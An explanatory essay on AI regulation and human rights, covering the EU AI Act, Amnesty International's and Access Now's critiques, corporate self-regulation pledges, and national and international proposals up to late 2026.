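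An export ban might miss a lot, as Amnesty's own example shows. Amnesty found cameras made by the Dutch company TKH Security in the surveillance network in occupied East Jerusalem. An ordinary camera is not an AI system, so extending the Act's bans to exports would probably not have stopped that sale. The Act also has no ban on selling live facial recognition that could be extended to exports, because it prohibits only certain uses of the technology.

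### A risk score for asylum applicants

Suppose a border agency buys software that scores each asylum applicant from 0 to 100 for the risk that their claim is false. Anyone above 70 goes to a special unit for a longer, more sceptical interview. A woman who fled Eritrea scores 82, mainly because officials rejected many earlier applicants who had travelled by the same route.

The Act allows this. Its ban on predicting crime does not apply because the software estimates whether a claim is false, not whether she will commit an offence. The software is high-risk because the Act's list includes AI that helps examine asylum claims. Suppliers of listed systems can sometimes declare that theirs is not high-risk, an exception that the campaigners attribute to heavy industry lobbying. The exception does not apply here because the software profiles people.

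The supplier therefore has to document the system, check its data for bias and make human oversight possible. The agency has to assign trained staff to oversee the system, and it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. However, the campaigners point out that the Act does not explicitly require the agency to decide whether the risks it lists are acceptable under human rights law, or to consult refugees about them.

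The woman should learn that AI helped with the decision. If the agency rejects her claim on the basis of the score, she can generally ask for an explanation of the score's role. The public learns much less, because a journalist who searches the EU database will not find the system, and a researcher cannot read the agency's impact assessment there. This matters because an explanation of one case cannot show whether the software gives Eritreans higher scores than other applicants with similar evidence. Someone has to compare many cases to find that out.

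Amnesty would ban the system. In 2023 Hakobyan asked lawmakers to prohibit profiling and risk assessment systems, including those used to "decide on asylum claims". Under such a ban, officials would have to judge the woman's claim on her own account and evidence. They could still examine a passport that looked forged, because they would be suspicious of a particular document.

The agency has too few interviewers, and officials without software also have hunches about nationalities and routes. The agency could cite both problems in defence of the score, but the score was built from the same officials' past decisions and makes their hunches look like measurements. A mistake could also send someone back to persecution, so the case for a ban is stronger here than for software that picks benefit payments to recheck. Public registration, a smaller reform, would let outsiders look for the pattern,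 but it would not help the woman in time.

### Mahmoudi's verdict and Amnesty's

In 2023, Mahmoudi ended a longer plea for regulation in MIT Sloan Management Review by calling the Act "a really good first attempt". He complained that companies can present chatbots as permanently unfinished and so keep putting off responsibility for their effects. He said the time to regulate "was yesterday". He praised the Act for reflecting an understanding of what AI can do to people's rights, but did not discuss its articles.

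In March 2024, Amnesty International responded to the final law much more harshly than Mahmoudi had to the draft. Hakobyan said the law "fails to take basic human rights principles on board" and that the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of people, though he called the adoption of the world's first rules on AI "a milestone". Amnesty had earlier welcomed the ban in the Parliament's version.

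### The Act in December 2026

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. That month, the Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on them, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. In the guidelines, the Commission interprets the bans fairly literally. For example, the bans in principle do not cover purely place-based crime prediction or software that infers emotions from written words alone.

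The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that in September 2025 digital rights groups asked the EU to keep to its timetable, and Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a Parliament committee that the Commission was not considering a complete overhaul. The Parliament nevertheless approved amendments known as the digital omnibus on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

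The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the duties for systems like the asylum software until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so keeping the old date would have raised costs unreasonably. That is a reasonable excuse for a company that does not yet know how regulators will test its product. But the regulation also postpones Article 26, which includes the duty to seek authorisation for a retrospective face search. The excuse is less convincing there, because authorisation depends on a court or other authority and hardly at all on a technical standard.

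The delay also matters after 2027, because a supplier that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such older systems comply. A border agency that wants to avoid the rules for as long as possible therefore has a reason to buy before the deadline.

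Some smaller changes let agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment, and let suppliers register less information when they decide that a listed system is not high-risk. Another change could help people who suspect discrimination. It allows, but does not require, more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

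The omnibus did not change the surveillance bans or their exceptions, but it added bans on AI that creates realistic sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that creates child sexual abuse material. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover both sale and use, and a supplier can break them by failing to prevent foreseeable misuse. In that respect, they are closer to Amnesty's idea of a ban than the rule on live facial recognition is.

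Italy has become an important test of that rule. In July 2026 its government was preparing a decree to allow live identification, and a Commission spokesperson reminded it that the Act prohibits the practice "barring strictly limited exceptions", Eunews reported. The cabinet changed parts of the decree after the warning and approved it on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The safeguards include checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives and the deletion of images after seven days, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports. Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi promised "no generalised Big Brother", according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

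After the December 2023 deal, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said the EU had "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition across the bloc". Legally, that was an overstatement, because the Act gives no police force permission to do anything. But the Italian government included its permission in a decree meant to bring national law into line with the Act, which is much what she feared. Defenders of the Act can point out that it gave the Commission grounds to object, and that the final decree had more safeguards than the draft.

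One provision of Italy's decree may still conflict with the Act. Il Sole 24 Ore found that the decree seems to let police keep some images collected without the required authorisation, but does not specify when. The Act requires police to delete the data if a judge refuses permission, but exempts images they obtained lawfully under another law. It is unclear whether the Italian clause fits within that exemption. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October, while the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights monitored concerns about privacy and surveillance.

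## Rights or risk levels as the basis of law, and the case against self-regulation

Rights groups objected to the method behind the EU AI Act before the European Commission published its proposal. They wanted a law that started from people's rights rather than one that sorted AI systems by risk. The two methods can lead to quite different results for the same software.

In November 2025, Swedish authorities suspended a program that looks for benefit fraud after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Suppose another agency, which pays benefits to 100,000 people, wants to buy a similar model. In a trial, the model flags 5,000 people, and 500 of them turn out to have committed fraud. The other 4,500 go through an investigation although they committed no fraud.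 Half of those 4,500 are single mothers, who make up only a fifth of claimants.

Under a risk-based law such as the AI Act, the model would probably count as high-risk, and the supplier would have to make it safer. The supplier might retrain the model so that it wrongly flagged far fewer single mothers, while the agency taught its officers to question the scores. The supplier has to keep reducing the risk until it judges the remainder acceptable, and for most kinds of high-risk system it also checks its own compliance. The agency can then start using the model, even if thousands of innocent people still face investigation.

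Under a rights-based law, the agency could not start using the model until it had shown that random checks or clearer forms could not do the job, and that catching 500 people is worth investigating 4,500 innocent ones. Amnesty goes further and wants to ban risk profiling in social security altogether.

### Who has to prove it

Mahmoudi does not compare the two methods in his main interviews and statements on AI law, but Access Now, a digital rights organisation that has campaigned alongside Amnesty, contrasts them sharply. Its paper *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* accepts that risk assessment works well when a company is measuring hazards to its own operations. But a risk-based AI law would have the company weigh its operational risks against other people's rights, and a company selling a product has a motive to find that the danger is small.

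Access Now also worries that regulators will wrongly classify harmful systems as "low risk", so that nobody checks them. For example, software that guesses people's gender from their faces seems trivial to many buyers, but it systematically misgenders trans people. Access Now thinks even the label "high-risk" is too weak for remote biometric identification, because it implies that safeguards could make the risk tolerable.

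Its remedy is a human rights impact assessment for every AI application, in business and government. Anyone who wants to develop or use an AI system would have to show that it does not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would assess the system before launch and regularly afterwards.

The point about motive is hard to dispute, and it applies to a supplier that judges its own remaining risk. The demand for universal assessments is harder to defend. Access Now presents the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a model of rights-based law, and quotes European regulators who said people's data rights apply "regardless of the level of the risks". Yet the GDPR itself requires a full impact assessment only when the use of data is likely to create a high risk.

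Access Now also calls rights "non-negotiable" and objects to balancing them against companies' interests. But the human rights test involves balancing too, because proportionality weighs privacy against a public aim such as catching fraudsters. The objection has some force, since a company's profit is not a public aim, but both methods still weigh interests. They differ more in who does the weighing and what happens when the evidence is poor. In the benefits example, doubt about the model's effects would delay it under Access Now's scheme, while under the AI Act the supplier could resolve the doubt in its own favour.

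The two methods can also work together, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed in *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021). An impact assessment would come first, overseen by a regulator or independent expert and with input from affected communities. Depending on the result, the system would face a ban, a moratorium or duties graded by risk. The assessment would start with whether the technology even works for its stated purpose, and could end there.

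Access Now became less absolute after reading the proposed Act. Its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the proposal "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. In an early letter, Amnesty International similarly welcomed the idea that some uses pose an unacceptable risk but said the proposal fell far short.

### The defence of risk levels

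Supporters of risk levels mainly argue that burdens should be proportionate to risk. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system worth around €170,000 comply with the law. That expense is modest for software that can lead to someone losing their benefits, but would be pointless for a spam filter. Fourteen EU governments argued in 2020 that high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied that the purpose of classifying risks is to protect people, and that keeping the list short should not be a goal in itself.

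Both arguments can be right. Regulators have limited staff, and reading an assessment of every spam filter would leave them less time for the benefits model. Access Now could answer that a spam filter needs only a one-page assessment. But then someone has to decide which systems get one page and which get a hundred, which means classifying them by risk.

Some rights advocates defend the Act's method on other grounds. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI* points out that legislators cannot predict every misuse, but a duty to look for and reduce risks at every stage also covers products not yet invented.

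The Act also contains some of what its critics want. Its prohibitions work like a rights-based law, because documenting a prohibited practice doesn't make it legal. Public agencies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The benefits agency would have to describe how and how often it will use the model, whom the model may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. It would then have to notify the regulator. But as campaigners complained, the agency need not explicitly decide whether the harm is acceptable, so it could accurately describe the 4,500 pointless investigations and still use the model.

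Leufer, Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the move away from the GDPR's model weakens the Act's protection of human rights. They also expect other countries to copy it. Leufer works for Access Now and Hidvegi used to, so the article develops the organisation's argument more than it independently confirms it. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the common academic view that EU rules on AI are fundamentally rights-driven, and trace the rules to Europe's particular culture, politics and history. They agree with Access Now that the rights language is misleading, but conclude that other countries should not assume they should follow Europe.

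### Outcomes, and products that are never finished

Damini Satija criticized the Act for following trends in technology. She told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023 that lawmakers had promised a "future-proof" law but did not know how to fit chatbots into it when chatbots became popular. She wanted laws to name the outcomes they are meant to prevent, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, whatever technology causes them.

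The lawmakers eventually solved their problem by adding separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. That kept the Act up to date, though by the method she had criticised. Her alternative also has a weakness. Discrimination was already illegal when the Dutch authorities used "non-Dutch nationality" to look for fraud, so outlawing the outcome did not prevent it. An agency buying software needs to know beforehand what it must do, and such duties usually refer to particular kinds of system. Amnesty's own proposals for bans do too, naming facial recognition, risk profiling and standalone generative AI.

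Mahmoudi thought it better to test a system's effects on human rights before any rollout than to remove bias from one that officials had already decided to use. Satija began even earlier, by asking whether the task needs automation at all.

A test before launch would catch some failures, and could have shown that the benefits model wrongly flags single mothers. But Mahmoudi also believes that a system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it, and those effects may appear only in use. A laboratory test of the San Francisco housing tool would not have revealed that social workers would treat its scores as decisions. This view therefore supports repeated checks, like those Access Now wants, at least as strongly as a single test before launch.

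Repeated checks would also suit the chatbots that Mahmoudi described to MIT Sloan Management Review as being in "perpetual beta", beta being the stage when companies release unfinished software for testing. He thought regulation should begin once a product is "out in the open" and affecting people, even if the model is still growing. This is a sensible rule, because a harmful answer is just as harmful when the company considers the product unfinished.

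### Google's pledge

Where no law applies, companies mostly set the limits on their own products. *Violations in the Shell* (2026), Amnesty International's briefing behind its proposed ban on chatbots built by scraping, concludes that without enforcement, the usage policies AI companies ask customers to accept merely shift responsibility from the company to the user. Amnesty wants states to require human rights impact assessments before anyone deploys generative AI. These assessments would cover the whole supply chain, down to the minerals in the chips.

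Some companies already carry out such assessments voluntarily. Microsoft told Amnesty that an independent firm had assessed its generative AI products between September 2024 and April 2025. Amazon said it had assessed its cloud business in 2025, but as far as Amnesty knew it had not published the resulting plans. Even when a voluntary assessment is thorough, the company decides whether outsiders can read it.

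Google is the best-known example of a company changing its mind. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that breaks international norms, and technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

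On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, saying that businesses and governments needed to work together on AI that "supports national security". In the accompanying blog post, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead a global competition over the technology.

Mahmoudi responded two days later, in Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025). He said the decision would let Google sell products that power mass surveillance, software that speeds up "the decision to kill", and drones for semi-automated "signature strikes", attacks on people chosen for their patterns of behaviour. He asked Google to restore its commitment and asked governments to pass binding rules based on human rights. He said "the facade of self-regulation" must not distract from the need for legislation.

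Calling the pledge a "facade" is a little unfair, because it lasted more than six years and followed the loss of a contract. Mahmoudi evidently thought it was worth something, since he asked for it back. But it was always narrower than it sounded. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in other areas, and in 2022 it won a share of a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. In July 2025, five months after the reversal, it agreed to develop prototype AI for the US military, including for "warfighting", according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. It is unclear whether the old pledge would have ruled that out, and only Google could have decided.

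Google's reason supports putting the limits into law, since many people would prefer an elected government, rather than a company's managers, to decide what an army may buy. But it does not justify having no limits in the meantime.

### Three promises from June 2020

After a police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies made similar promises in the same week, so their promises are a broader test.

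IBM went first. On 8 June 2020, its chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2023, IBM signed a contract worth about £54.7 million with Britain's Home Office for a biometric matching system that would include faces as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system would not be general-purpose or work on live video. That may be literally true, but few people who read the 2020 announcement would have expected the company to be helping police match faces three years later.

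Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, and in 2021 extended the pause until further notice. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the software has many uses besides comparing faces and that its pause still applied, but outsiders had no obvious way to check.

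Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Congress still had not passed such a law in 2024, when Microsoft extended the restriction to a newer service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models.

These episodes support part of the case for self-regulation. The three companies acted within four days, whereas the EU's first bans took effect almost four years after the law was proposed. The companies knew their products well, could cut off customers directly, and acted where American federal law offered almost nothing. Companies can also use their own rules to try out future laws. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, notes that the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments by the AI company Anthropic, was designed as a testbed for practices its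 designers hoped binding regulation would later require.

But Alais also calls such commitments "discretions", which a company can revoke. Microsoft's is the most encouraging of the three, since it has lasted and grown. Even so, an American police force could still buy facial recognition from a specialist such as Clearview AI, which had made no such promise. A company that gives up sales while its competitors carry on loses revenue, and the police get the software anyway. A law would bind every supplier, so a company that means to keep its promise has good reason to want one.

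### From city councils to treaties

Sam Ransbotham, a host of the podcast who once worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, asked where such laws should come from. He had in mind a global body like the agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Mahmoudi agreed that AI needs binding global rules, in war as well as civilian life. But he said cities had produced the quickest results, because residents are good at pressing their local representatives to act, and he expected local campaigns to create demand for the larger agreements.

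Mahmoudi mentioned Portland, Oregon, where the council voted in September 2020 to ban facial recognition by city agencies, including the police, and by private businesses in places open to the public. New York council members considered a ban in residential buildings in 2023, but the council did not pass it that year. That ban would have restricted landlords but not the police department whose searches he had investigated.

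Local laws are quick to pass but fairly easy to undo or avoid. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. San Francisco's council had forbidden its police to use the technology, but officers asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. These cases are consistent with Mahmoudi's view of local laws as a beginning, and they show why a city cannot solve the problem alone.

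A British proposal from September 2026 shows what national duties might look like. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, concluded that existing law mostly applies to organisations that use AI and places too little responsibility on its developers. The committee said that large technology companies can pass liability on to customers who have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it, and developers can choose whether to cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute.

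The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill that would require everyone in the supply chain, including developers, to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. According to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), these duties would depend on each company's role and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or use them. A new regulator could punish violations and, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), take systems off the market. The committee would ban AI that infers emotions, as well as very powerful systems that might escape human control.

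The committee calls its approach risk-based, and shopping software would face only light duties. Yet prior approval would put the burden of proof on the supplier, roughly as Access Now wants. The supplier of the benefits model would need permission before selling it, and could not avoid this by calling the model unfinished. An academic submission to the inquiry, *Written evidence (RAI0087)*, likewise combined risk levels with a "reverse burden of proof", but that burden would apply later, when victims of algorithmic discrimination seek redress.

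The proposed ban on "inappropriate" profiling and use of biometric data is much vaguer. The committee left the details to a public consultation, in which police forces and Amnesty would define "inappropriate" very differently.

In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no dedicated bill had appeared by October 2026. The committee also wants Britain to keep a leading role in international summits and agreements on AI safety. Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman (2024), of Amnesty's technology staff, saw no need to choose between national and international rules, but warned in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that global discussions must not come at the expense of national law.

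The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights gives some support to that warning. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was still negotiating the treaty in April 2024, when Amnesty International set out its objections in *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024). The draft contained principles where Amnesty wanted obligations, and it let each state decide whether to ban anything and whether to apply the treaty directly to companies. Governments kept both choices in the treaty they adopted that May. Britain has signed but not ratified it, and the parliamentary committee wants the AI Bill to give it full effect.

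Amnesty International had also asked for two bans on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. One would cover weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. The other would cover weapons that use sensors to target people, even under human control. The final treaty excludes national defence, so any such ban depends on other negotiations. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, a process that Mahmoudi called "long-winded" in 2023.
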